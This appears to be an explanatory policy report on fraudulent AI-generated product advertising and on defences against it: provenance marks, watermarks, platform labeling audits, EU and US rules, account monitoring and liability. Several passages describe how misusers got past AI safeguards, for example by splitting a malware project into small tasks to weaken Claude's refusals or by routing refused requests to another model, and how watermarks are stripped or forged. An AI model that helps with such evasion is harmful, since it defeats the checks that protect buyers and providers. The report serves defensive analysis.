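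Campaign tools that make many versions of an advertisement can check them for contradictions. An honest lamp shop might test four actors who say the lamp is bright. But if each of four men says that he makes the lamps himself in his garage, at most one of them is telling the truth. The campaign tool can detect this because it has all four scripts, while a model asked for only one of the videos cannot.

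More context doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse. In the study by Mai and colleagues, one model declined a request after noting that the earlier questions pointed to malicious intent. When the researchers repeated the same conversation, it supplied technical details. A dishonest seller can also divide the work among several tools so that none of them has enough information to detect the contradiction. Monitoring an account over weeks would reveal more than any single session, but the provider would have to do it.

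### Asking for a photograph of the item

An image tool could also follow Opus's approach with the patio furniture and offer something useful to honest sellers but not to fraudsters, such as an advertising picture based on photographs of the real item.

The tool would first prompt the seller for photographs of the robe from several sides. To make stolen pictures harder to use, it could accept only photographs taken in its own app, with a code on a slip of paper next to the robe. The software would then separate the robe from its background and generate a room around it, changing only the lighting on the robe. The seller would also enter the robe's measurements, because a generated room can make a small object look large.

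Pictures of clothes on a generated person are more difficult, because the software has to redraw the garment. The tool could compare the result with the photographs and reject it if the hemline, the color or the number of buttons had changed. The limit would be hard to set, because a strict comparison would reject natural folds and a loose one would let the software narrow the waist. Video adds the problems of judging how warm the robe looks and how brightly it glows. Written claims also need a source. With photographs of Xie's novel, the tool would have kept the sword on its cover intact, but it would have needed the publisher's description to avoid calling a horror story a lighthearted adventure.

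The photograph requirement works best against products that nobody makes. No seller can photograph a $20 mug carved from amethyst, and a seller who photographs the thin robe that buyers will receive has to advertise a thin robe. But a photograph shows only that an item exists, not that the seller has any stock. A fraudster can buy one good robe, photograph it and ship thin ones to buyers. An $80 robe would take 1% of the $8,000 that the invented robe seller had left before production costs.

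Honest sellers would sometimes pay more. A dropshipper with 30 products might have to order 30 samples, which would cost $300 at $10 each and could take weeks to arrive. A shop that sells a dress in 12 colors would need 12 sets of photographs, or a tool that can change the color reliably. Sellers taking pre-orders and carpenters who build each table to order have nothing to photograph yet. The tool could accept drawings or earlier work from them and label the result as a design for something not yet made. Fraudsters would try to use the same exception, so the label would have to stay on the picture in the advertisement.

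A dishonest seller could also avoid the requirement for original photographs by using a general image generator, so a tool company that introduced it alone would mostly lose customers. The requirement would have more effect if platforms imposed it, because a seller can choose among many image generators but still needs somewhere to advertise. TikTok Shop already bars fully generated product pictures from its listings, so asking sellers there for the original photographs would be a small extra step.

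## Marking generated images and video

TikTok Shop can enforce its ban on fully generated product pictures only if it can recognize them, which gets harder as image models improve. Provenance marking gives a platform stronger evidence than the picture's appearance. The company that runs the image model attaches a record to the file, or hides a pattern in the picture, to show that AI generated it. EU law has required this for new image tools since August 2026 and for older ones since December 2.

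### Signed records and hidden patterns

Phone photographs carry metadata, which is information stored in the file with the picture, such as the date and camera model. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signed metadata, called content credentials, that makes such edits detectable.

Suppose an image generator makes the picture of a woman in a heated robe, and its software records which tool made the picture, when, and that AI was involved. The software then calculates a code from the picture's data, adds it to the record, and signs the record with a key that only the company holds. A platform or shopper with checking software can confirm whose signature it is and recalculate the code. If someone has changed the record or the picture, the check fails. Editing programs that support the standard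 can add their own signed entries, so the file may also show that the seller later replaced the background.

This guarantee has limits. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the check skips certain parts of the file, and that the standard's advocates have sometimes overstated what the standard delivers. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that valid credentials don't prove that the content is true. The credentials show who signed the record, and the viewer still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

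Credentials are also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the record, and re-encoding and most uploads remove it too, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A shopper who finds no credentials therefore can't conclude that the picture is a photograph.

An invisible watermark survives more edits because it is part of the picture. The best-documented one is Google's SynthID, described in *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). A program called the encoder makes slight changes to the finished picture, and another called the decoder later checks for them. Google trains the two programs with everyday edits, such as resizing, cropping, compression and photo filters, applied between encoding and decoding.

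Let *x* be a picture, *f* the encoder, *g* the decoder and *τ* one of those edits. Training searches for the *f* and *g* that make the fewest mistakes, where *g* should answer "marked" for *τ*(*f*(*x*)) and "unmarked" for *τ*(*x*). The marked picture must also stay close to the original:

*d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

Here *d* measures how different two pictures look, and *ε* is the largest difference allowed. A larger *ε* makes the watermark sturdier but easier to notice. To check that *ε* was small enough, Google's researchers compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one, aiming to be right only about half the time. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. The watermark can also carry a number, which a provider could use to trace a picture back to an account.

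Only someone with access to the decoder can read the watermark. Companies have a reason to restrict access, because an attacker with access could keep editing a picture until the decoder no longer detected the watermark. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, looked for detectors from thirteen companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

A determined seller can remove a watermark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and instead try to make removal difficult and expensive. Young and colleagues cite researchers who removed watermarks almost completely with little damage to the picture. They also warn of the reverse attack, adding a watermark to a genuine photograph so that it appears to be generated. A rival could do this to an honest shop's product photos.

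Young and colleagues recommend using signed records and watermarks together. If an upload strips the signed record, a checker can use the number in the watermark to find a stored copy. This protects against accidental loss, but not against a seller who uses an image model that adds no marks.

### How often platforms act on the marks

Most shoppers will never run software to check for a mark, so a mark helps them only if the platform reads it and shows a label. Indicator has tested twice whether platforms do this. In its first audit, published in October 2025, platforms labeled 169 of 516 posts that contained AI images or video. For the second test, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms.

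The most recent test is from September 2026. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked ten popular tools for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down a street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so the researchers had 17 files. They uploaded these as ordinary posts, and 24 hours later the platforms had labeled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

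| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

The two tests used different tools and few files, so the table can't show exactly how much Instagram improved. Two of the 17 files, from a tool called Luma, had a visible watermark but no marking that software could read. Excluding those two files, the platforms labeled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%.

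The remaining gaps are hard to excuse. All four platforms labeled everything from Google's Gemini, but TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files even though they carried content credentials. YouTube missed OpenAI's video, although in a March test it had labeled everything Indicator made with OpenAI's tools, according to *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary of that test by the news-industry standards body IPTC.

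Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where they could. Most of the original signals had disappeared, but OpenAI's and Google's checking tools still recognized those companies' files. TikTok was the only platform that consistently attached new signals to content it had labeled. A seller who downloads a robe video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore post a file without its original credentials. The detection methods TikTok and YouTube disclose rely partly on C2PA metadata, which is easily lost when files are downloaded and reposted.

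Nobody in these tests tried to avoid a label, yet 39% of uploads escaped one. A fraudster who uploads a screenshot instead of the original file should escape more often, so 61% is probably near the upper limit for the share of dishonest sellers' uploads that get labelled.

In the same study, the researchers collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube to find out what ordinary users see. They searched for 15 keywords on subjects such as war, floods and elections, and five on AI, then examined 500 of the posts by hand. Among the posts found with the 15 general keywords, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. The deepfakes in the sample with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

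These posts were not advertisements, and a platform may treat paid content differently. The researchers also counted only pictures with clear signs of generation, so they probably missed the best fakes. The platform had put an AI label on five posts that the researchers judged real or couldn't decide about.

Some labels are also hard to find because Instagram and YouTube put them only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. In the full sample, 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible, compared with 82% of YouTube's and all of TikTok's and X's.

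### What Article 50 requires in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark everything their AI systems generate in a form that software can read, and to make a way of detecting the marks available. A provider is a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, so it may be the company that supplies the model or the maker of a generation tool. The marking must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems as far as is technically feasible. Companies can sign a code of practice to show compliance, which generally calls for several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

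Anyone who uses an AI system for professional purposes, such as a shop making an advertisement, is a deployer and must visibly disclose deepfakes. Deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers don't see it. People who post for fun are exempt, but under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July, any activity that regularly earns money is professional. That presumably includes an affiliate who posts generated clips for commission.

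Both duties began on August 2, 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to introduce marking, but deployers had no grace period.

The Commission's examples of deepfakes include a generated product image that can mislead people about the product's actual appearance, characteristics or use, for instance by making it look better than it is. An image of a real car against a generated background isn't a deepfake, as long as the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car.

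An image can meet the Act's definition even if the product it shows does not exist. The definition refers to content that resembles "existing" objects, but the Commission interprets this to include anything that could plausibly exist, and gives consumer goods as an example. A heated robe that nobody makes would qualify, and the amethyst mug probably would too. The Commission excludes things that defy the laws of physics, such as people flying unaided, but only if they have no potential to mislead. It is unclear whether this exclusion would cover the mug with glowing lava cracks and no battery.

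The Commission's standard is stricter than the average-consumer test in the rules on misleading advertising. An advertisement that will foreseeably reach children, the elderly or people who know little about AI can count as a deepfake if it would fool them, even if most shoppers would see through it. The advertiser's intention doesn't matter, so a shop could need a label if its image software narrows the waist of a real dress in a photo without the shop noticing. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

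The labeling duty adds little for phantom products, because a picture that misleads buyers about the goods already breaks consumer law. The Commission states that disclosing a deepfake doesn't make misleading advertising lawful. The duty matters more for invented people. A generated influencer who tests a real product needs a standard label even if every claim is true, and so do simulated customers in a teleshopping-style video. The portraits of Eileen and Patrick would very likely need one too.

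The deployer's duty would not cover Eileen's farewell message, because it generally excludes advertising copy and product descriptions unless they make claims about matters such as health or safety. It probably excludes generated reviews for the same reason. Providers still have to mark generated text, but Young and colleagues explain that text watermarks don't survive paraphrasing and work poorly on short passages, such as a typical product review.

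Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small businesses. If the invented robe seller's $50,000 in orders were its turnover for a full year, the largest possible fine would be $1,500, compared with the $22,000 it spent on advertising. The Act also covers sellers outside the EU who foresee that their advertisements will be seen there, although fines may be hard to collect from them.

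### Rules in other countries

Most rules elsewhere also apply first to the companies that make the tools. According to Young and colleagues, China requires these companies to label generated content that could mislead the public, and forbids anyone to delete or hide the labels. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell users clearly when realistic images, voices or video come from AI.

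California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026. Providers must hide a mark in generated content and offer users an optional visible one, which a dishonest seller can decline. Large platforms must begin detecting marks and showing them to users in January 2027. The law requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, but Young and colleagues doubt that current methods can achieve this.

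In March 2026, Indicator listed India and Vietnam among the places where rules on AI labels had been approved or were about to take effect. According to Indicator's *AI labels*, the British government was still considering a requirement that month.

In December 2025, New York's governor signed a law that requires advertisers, starting in June 2026, to disclose a synthetic performer if they know that the advertisement contains one. The law covers an AI-generated customer praising a robe, but not a generated picture of the robe by itself.

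### Why a mark says little about the goods

Even a perfectly reliable mark would do little to separate dishonest sellers from honest ones, because both generate pictures.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 advertisements, 50 (5%) are fraudulent, and sellers used AI to generate 90% of the fraudulent ones and 60% of the honest ones. If every generated advertisement carries a mark, 45 fraudulent and 570 honest ones are marked. The probability that a marked advertisement is fraudulent is then 45/615, or about 7%, compared with 5% for all advertisements, so a mark gives a shopper little reason to cancel an order.

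The result gets worse when marks can disappear. Suppose 60% of marks survive in files from honest sellers, who don't try to remove them, but only 20% survive in files from fraudsters, who do.

| | Marked and fraudulent | Marked and honest | Chance of fraud if marked | Chance of fraud if unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All marks survive | 45 | 570 | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| Fraudsters remove most marks | 9 | 342 | 2.6% | 6.3% |

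In the second row, a marked advertisement is less likely to be fraudulent than an unmarked one. A platform that treated marks as a warning would mostly penalize honest sellers and encourage others to remove marks by taking screenshots. These numbers are invented, but the reversal happens whenever fraudsters remove marks often enough to outweigh their heavier use of AI.

### When a mark contradicts the seller

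A mark is far more useful when the seller has made a claim about the picture. Suppose all 1,000 advertisements include the words "handmade, photographed in our workshop". An honest seller who writes this has a photograph, so marks should be rare among honest advertisements. If 2% of them carry one anyway, perhaps because the owner used an AI tool to remove a ladder from the background, there are 19 marked honest advertisements and the same 45 marked fraudulent ones. The chance that a marked advertisement is fraudulent is then 45/64, or about 70%.

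The chance that a marked advertisement is fraudulent stays high even if fraudsters remove most marks. With the survival rates from the table, about 9 fraudulent and 11 honest advertisements are marked, so the chance of fraud is 44%. But the platform then catches only about 9 of the 50 fraudsters.

Either figure would justify asking the seller for the original photograph, which the honest seller with the ladder can send, but neither justifies a ban. Content credentials can sometimes make the request unnecessary, because they can record which edits someone made and where. A watermark alone may not distinguish an AI-edited background, which is harmless here, from a fully generated pair of boots, which contradicts the claim.

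This use also fits the reasoning in the Colgate case, where how a picture was made mattered because the seller offered it as proof. If the files still carried marks, the same check could expose the lamp makers' garage videos, the newspaper front page about Henry's farewell and buyers' generated photographs of damaged goods.

The check should rely on verified marks, not on software that guesses from appearance. Platforms have wrongly flagged a great deal of work by creators who pride themselves on not using AI, according to YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026). Such mistakes would hurt real craftspeople most, because they are the ones who truthfully claim their pictures are photographs.

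Signed metadata can also help honest sellers. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera that attaches content credentials, and Google's Pixel 10 phone also attaches them. A bootmaker could photograph each pair and let buyers check the signature. But Young and colleagues warn that signatures from ordinary offline cameras deserve high confidence only if the device has secure hardware. Even a perfect signature shows only that a camera took the picture, and a fraudster can photograph a generated picture on a screen.

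### How labels affect buyers

The most relevant experiment on how people react to labels used news posts, not advertisements. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) asked 1,354 people to judge true and false claims accompanied by either human-made or AI-generated images. Labeling the AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the false claims shown with them, but also less likely to believe the true ones, and more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images.

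If shoppers react the same way, labels would help sellers who steal photographs. The fake Jo Malone calendar offer used genuine pictures, so it would carry no label and might look safer. An honest shop that showed a real dress on a generated model would lose some trust.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a review of research on labels, cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that that person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The effects on behavior seem smaller. Some of the reviewed studies found that plain AI labels barely changed whether people intended to engage with a post. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) likewise reports that labels had limited effects beyond reducing perceived accuracy.

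For *Signals of Provenance* (2025), Ide, Park and colleagues interviewed 28 people, 13 of them blind or with low vision, while they looked at AI-generated media on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Participants often overlooked the platforms' AI labels and relied on titles, descriptions and comments instead. Blind participants had particular trouble because many indicators are purely visual.

A notice that a seller's claim contradicts the file might affect shoppers more than a plain "AI-generated" label. *AI-washing* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants learned both whether a company claimed to use AI and whether it did. Their average intention to buy was 3.39 when a company truthfully denied using AI and 2.12 when the denial was false, a large difference by the usual statistical standards. The participants spent no money, and they were given the truth directly, which a platform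 can do only when a mark has survived. Still, a shopper who reads "The seller describes this as a photograph, but its file indicates that AI generated it" learns something about the seller, whereas "AI-generated" alone would apply equally to an honest shop that has the product in stock.

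## Watching accounts, checking identity and sharing warnings

A watermark that carries an account number can link one advertisement to everything else the same account generated. The AI provider may already have much of that record because it handled the requests. It can't judge a seller's honesty from one request to generate a woman in a glowing robe, but it might be able to after seeing the account's next 300 requests.

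### What an account reveals

An account that generates advertisements for a robe, a lamp, a pet brush and a cap, each under a different brand, may belong to someone testing phantom products until one sells, or to an advertising agency. An agency can name its clients, and the provider's staff can check whether they exist.

An invented owner who appears in ads for several shops is stronger evidence than a stock presenter, whom many honest advertisers share. The same widow can't be closing three different shops after working 29 years in each. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a group very likely in Cambodia used ChatGPT to promote at least six fake law firms to people who had already lost money to fraud. In some cases the same "attorney" worked for several of the firms.

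Scammers also generate customer reviews for products they have invented, according to Trend Micro's *Reimagining Fraud Operations*. When someone requests reviews, a provider could search for the product. If nobody has ever offered it for sale, the reviews can't describe a real purchase.

The odds used earlier for single requests also work for accounts. In this invented example, one account in 100 belongs to a fraudster.

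| What the account shows | Fraudsters who do this | Honest users who do this | Chance that the account is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for many unrelated brands | 30% | 3% | 9% |
| One invented owner under several shop names | 20% | 0.1% | 67% |
| Both, if they are independent | 6% | 0.003% | 95% |

The figure in the last row is too high because anyone who runs several shops will also advertise several brands, so the two clues partly overlap. The true figure is closer to 67%, which is enough to justify asking the user some questions.

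### From a pattern to a ban

Staff can't read every conversation. In March 2025 Anthropic described using classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for signs of harm, together with tools that summarize large numbers of conversations to reveal patterns across them. Investigators then examine the suspicious accounts and look for others that belong to the same people, for instance by using an email address. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The provider closes the linked accounts and uses what it learned to recognize the group if it returns.

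OpenAI looks at behavior over time because much of the abuse it finds consists of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text or creating a website.

Users can hide misuse by splitting the work across accounts or into small tasks. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian malware developer who used free accounts in 16 separate organizations. Anthropic's model Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent once the developer broke the project into small tasks. A ghost store's owner could likewise generate a fictional widow's portrait from one account and her farewell letter from another, and the provider would have to link the accounts to detect the pattern.

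Bans also hit honest users. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, for violations of all kinds. Users filed 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number appealed. If unappealed bans were wrong equally often, about 47,000 bans in total would be wrongful. The true number may be lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, or higher, because honest users can often switch to another tool instead of appealing and because Anthropic is judging its own mistakes.

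### The network in Poipet

The clearest example of joint work with a platform began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts probably run from in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. The operators posed as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to their targets and to generate forged passports, legal notices and a fake cryptocurrency trading screen.

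Some users also made advertisements for jobs in Poipet that promised flights and accommodation, and kept records of workers' debts and fines. Some of the people using the accounts may therefore have been trafficked. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared identifying details with other companies and the authorities, and took unspecified steps to make it harder for the group to return. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets, but OpenAI could not establish how much money people lost.

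OpenAI doesn't explain what the lead contained, but a lead would help either company find the fraud among an enormous amount of ordinary activity. WhatsApp hears from the people scammers contact, while OpenAI has the drafts, forged documents and instructions to staff.

Information can also flow the other way. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes another operation, probably Cambodian, whose fake investment groups WhatsApp had banned. The operators then generated messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported the groups. A provider that sees such messages can tell that the ban hasn't ended the fraud. OpenAI and Meta each shared information on such groups, which led to further investigations and bans.

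Some of the published cases involved paid advertising. One Cambodian operation bought social media advertisements for a nonexistent dating club and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. OpenAI thinks these targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded. The people running an investment scam that very likely came from Nigeria asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy Latin Americans through social media advertising, how to hide their location, and whether their proposed advertisements complied with a platform's published rules. Honest advertisers ask about the rules too, but the question and the request for help hiding a location could together have prompted a warning to that platform before the advertisements ran.

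OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. That estimate can include only scams that OpenAI recognizes, and generating a picture of a robe for a phantom listing would normally count as ordinary use.

### No published case about goods

No AI provider or maker of a generation tool appears to have published a case in which it closed an account for running a fake shop or advertising goods that did not exist. The scams in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports mostly concern romance, investment, gambling and jobs. The closest cases are the dating club and the law firms, invented businesses that advertised services.

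Microsoft's *AI-powered deception* (April 2025) describes AI-generated storefronts with invented histories and testimonials, and customer-service chatbots that stall buyers to delay chargebacks. Most of the countermeasures it lists are outside the generation tools, such as browser warnings about imitation websites and checks for impersonation when someone creates a web address. Microsoft also blocked about 1.6 million automated sign-up attempts an hour, but it mentions no AI account closed over a fake shop. Some website-builder companies banned malicious sites that Gen's researchers reported to them, but the known examples imitated famous brands.

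Providers may ban dishonest shops without publishing the cases. Anthropic says it publishes its most notable and novel cases, and a shop selling nonexistent robes is neither. Some such sellers may be among the 1.45 million banned accounts, which Anthropic doesn't break down by type of fraud. Small losses are also less likely to trigger an investigation. But because nobody has published a case of this kind, outsiders can't judge how well account monitoring works against sellers of phantom products.

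### Identity checks, usage limits and payment records

A ban does little if the same person can open a new account. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that was reselling Claude access to researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new users for a government-issued ID and a live selfie, according to Okta, a company that sells identity software. Someone who passes such a check and is later banned needs another person's documents to come back, and the police have a name with which to start an investigation.

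Resellers weaken both effects. Okta found services that sell access to AI models at 70% to 90% below the subscription price, take cryptocurrency, and often ask for no personal information. One of them pools accounts that come with free credits and sends each customer's requests through whichever account it chooses. The name on a verified account may then be the reseller's, and a fraudster's requests are scattered among other customers' requests. Monitoring also becomes harder, because an account that produces advertisements for many unrelated brands may be serving many unrelated customers.

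Account resellers also target free trials. At one AI video company, Okta counted more than 105,000 sign-up attempts, probably by bots, from 251 internet addresses over about three years. It recommends requiring passkeys (login credentials stored on the user's device), which it hasn't seen in any sign-up fraud it tracks. Okta, which sells passkey support, concedes that passkeys won't stop a determined human. They would therefore hinder a reseller who needs thousands of accounts much more than a robe seller who needs one.

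Usage limits have the same weakness. The largest scam Anthropic described in 2026 was a network of more than 20 dating apps that passed off Claude as human matches. It sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, which any sensible limit would catch. But the invented robe seller needs at most about 200 videos, so a limit low enough to stop that seller would first stop honest brands that publish hundreds a month.

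A limit on the number of brands an account advertises is more useful as a trigger for an identity check. If 10,000 honest shops and 100 fraudulent ones use the same video tool, checking everyone means asking 100 honest shops for documents for every fraudster. If the provider checks only accounts that advertise more than five brands, and 2% of the honest shops and 30% of the fraudsters do so, it checks 200 honest shops and 30 fraudsters, or about seven to one. The other 70 fraudsters escape the check, but most small sellers never have to send a passport and a selfie. The provider could also accept a company registration from an agency instead of an employee's personal documents.

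Payment records are less of a burden on honest users, because paying customers have already supplied a card. Two accounts that pay with the same card probably have the same owner, as on Facebook. But fraudsters can use stolen or virtual cards, and a tool that required a card would shut out honest sellers who don't have one.

All these methods work better the longer a provider keeps its records, but keeping them longer reduces customers' privacy. Some business customers use services that promise to keep none of their data. The reseller that Anthropic banned in May used such a service to hide what its customers were asking. Ending that option would leave an honest shop's unreleased designs on another company's servers, where they could leak. A provider could keep less, for instance only the brand names in each account's advertisements and a code for each invented face, which would be enough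 to notice the same invented widow presented as the owner of three shops.

### When the seller goes elsewhere

A seller who loses an account can try another provider or use an open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download and run.

| Measure | If the seller moves to another provider | If the seller runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Account monitoring | Starts again with no history, unless the first provider sent a warning | Nobody sees the requests |
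| Identity check | Helps only if the new provider also asks | Nobody asks |
| Usage limit | The seller gets a second allowance | Only the computer's speed matters |
| Payment record | Helps only if the companies compare cards | No record for the model, though there may be one for rented computers |

Fraudsters often move between AI providers. The dating-app network used Claude for conversations and other companies' models to edit pictures and suggest replies, so Anthropic shared its findings with those companies. The reseller that Anthropic banned in May had built software that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

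Measures that fraudsters can evade may still reduce fraud by making it more expensive, and the robe seller's finances give an idea of how much. One vendor that Okta contacted wanted $40 for a ready-made account at the video company, which is trivial next to the seller's $8,000. That offer was a scam, so buying accounts also carries some risk. Worse advertisements would hurt the seller more. If a weaker model's videos brought in 27% fewer orders for the same advertising money, the seller would lose the whole $8,000.

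Anthropic found that its safeguards had pushed one virus researcher onto its weakest models, which limited the help they got. A weaker model probably wouldn't hinder a fraudulent seller as much, because advertising a robe is far less demanding and a model doesn't have to be the best available to fool someone scrolling on a phone. These measures probably deter people who wouldn't bother to set up their own model, and they slow down operators who run hundreds of shops. They do very little against one competent seller with a good computer.

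Lost selling time may cost a seller more than a new account. If the robe seller loses four days of sales in the four weeks before Christmas, that costs about $1,400, or 35 times the price of the account. But a provider's ban interrupts sales only if the platform removes the advertisements at the same time, because the seller has already downloaded the videos and the platform would otherwise keep showing them.

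### An exchange that starts with removed advertisements

Providers and platforms could share warnings by exchanging a small amount of information. For example, when a platform removes an advertisement for a robe because parcels never arrived, it would send the company whose tool made the advertisement the file as the seller uploaded it, the shop's web address and the reason for the removal. It would need to send the uploaded file because published copies often lose their identifying marks. It wouldn't need to send anything about the buyers.

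The provider would read the watermark or signed record and look up the account. It could also keep a fingerprint of each picture it generates, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes the picture, and search for a match. Even if only one mark in five survives, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten removed advertisements from the same seller is traceable (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The real chance is lower, because a seller who strips the marks from one file will usually do the same to the rest.

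A match should start an investigation but not decide it, because a fraudster may have copied the video from an honest shop. The account that made it would then belong to another victim. Staff would therefore look for the patterns described above. If the account had also made videos for seven other shops with the same widow, the provider would send the platform those shop names and the fingerprints of their advertisements. The platform could compare them with complaints and, where it has them, delivery records. It could then remove the fraudulent ones on the day the provider closes the account.

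The platform should also tell the provider which flagged shops turned out to be honest. The provider knows what a seller asked for but not what the buyer received, so it can't otherwise learn how often its suspicions are wrong. If 40 of 100 flagged accounts had shipped exactly what they showed, the provider would know to change its rules.

In the dating-app case, Anthropic published the web addresses and app names but gave the app-store publishers' identities only to Apple and Google. Names and payment details of suspected sellers could similarly go to the police instead of to every company in the exchange.

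A company that receives a warning doesn't have to act on it. Okta told Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, about one of the reselling services. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of one of the service's addresses but, as of mid-July 2026, had declined to act on another. An exchange would need deadlines for replies and a way to correct mistakes at both companies. Otherwise, a small shop that one company wrongly suspects could lose its picture tool and its advertising account on the same day, and have to appeal to two companies that each blame the other.

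## Who is answerable for the harm

A seller who lies about a product is liable to the buyer almost everywhere, but buyers often can't collect. *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nelson, 2024), an appeals court opinion, describes the losses of the two buyers who brought the case. Anastasia Groschen bought a toy for her toddler through a Facebook advertisement, received something that looked completely different, and couldn't get a refund from the vendor in China. Christopher Calise lost about $49 on a car-engine assembly kit that never came. Suing a foreign shop would have cost him far more than that.

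Even a seller who is caught may not have the money to repay buyers. In the invented robe example, buyers lost $40,000 after refunds, and the seller's profit of $7,920 would cover only a fifth of that loss. The seller had paid most of the rest to the platform for advertising. Groschen and Calise therefore sued Meta.

### What Section 230 protects

The main obstacle to such a suit in the United States is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

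American law traditionally held publishers liable for what they printed, but held distributors such as bookshops liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the material was unlawful. In 1995 a New York court treated the internet service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's libelous message because Prodigy removed some offensive posts. The ruling gave services an incentive to remove nothing, and Congress passed Section 230 to get rid of it.

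Section 230 protects a defendant if it runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else. To decide the second point, courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ask where the defendant's alleged duty comes from. A general duty to keep fraudulent advertisements off Facebook would require Meta to vet what other people post, so Section 230 blocks claims based on it. A claim that Meta broke its own promise to users can go ahead because that duty comes from contract. In 2024, the appeals court dismissed Groschen and Calise's claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, but let their contract claims continue.

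On the third point, a service loses protection if it "materially contributed" to what makes the content unlawful. A roommate-matching website did so by requiring users to state their sex and family status and then displaying their preferences. A service doesn't lose protection just by offering a neutral tool that some people misuse. Groschen and Calise argued that Meta had courted and trained Chinese advertisers even though it knew that nearly 30% of their advertisements broke its rules. The court considered this help neutral, partly because it did not always lead to fraud.

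Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the opinion, added a separate one urging the court to reconsider its precedents. He thinks Congress meant to give online services the protection that bookshops had, which ends when the distributor knows the material is unlawful. On that reading, Meta's internal estimates of how likely an advertiser is to be a fraudster would be important evidence, but under current precedent they don't defeat the protection.

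### When the platform writes part of the advertisement

Groschen and Calise's case did not involve generative AI. Two rulings by Judge Richard Seeborg on March 24, 2026 show more about what AI changes. Both concerned Facebook advertisements that drew people into buying Chinese penny stocks. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026), by a law professor, compares them.

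In *Suddeth*, two financial advisers whose likenesses the scammers had copied complained that Meta's algorithms amplified the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed the case, because the scammers alone had decided to lie and Meta's tools for spreading the lie were neutral. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Advantage+ had generated some of the false text and images. Seeborg let that case continue. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the words without the scammers' prompting, but wrote that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

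He built on a 2024 ruling in a suit by a businessman whom scammers had impersonated in cryptocurrency advertisements. The judge in that case found a factual dispute over whether Meta had helped create the advertisements by optimizing how they looked, according to the excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

| What the platform is accused of | Does Section 230 protect it? |
|---|---|
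| Carrying a fraudulent advertisement and courting the advertiser | Yes (*Calise*, 2024) |
| Showing it to the people most likely to respond | Yes (*Suddeth*, 2026) |
| Generating some of its false words or pictures | No, if the plaintiffs can prove it (*Bouck*, 2026) |
| Breaking its own promise to users | No (*Calise*), but the promise must be binding |
| Telling users that the service is safer than it is | Courts disagree |

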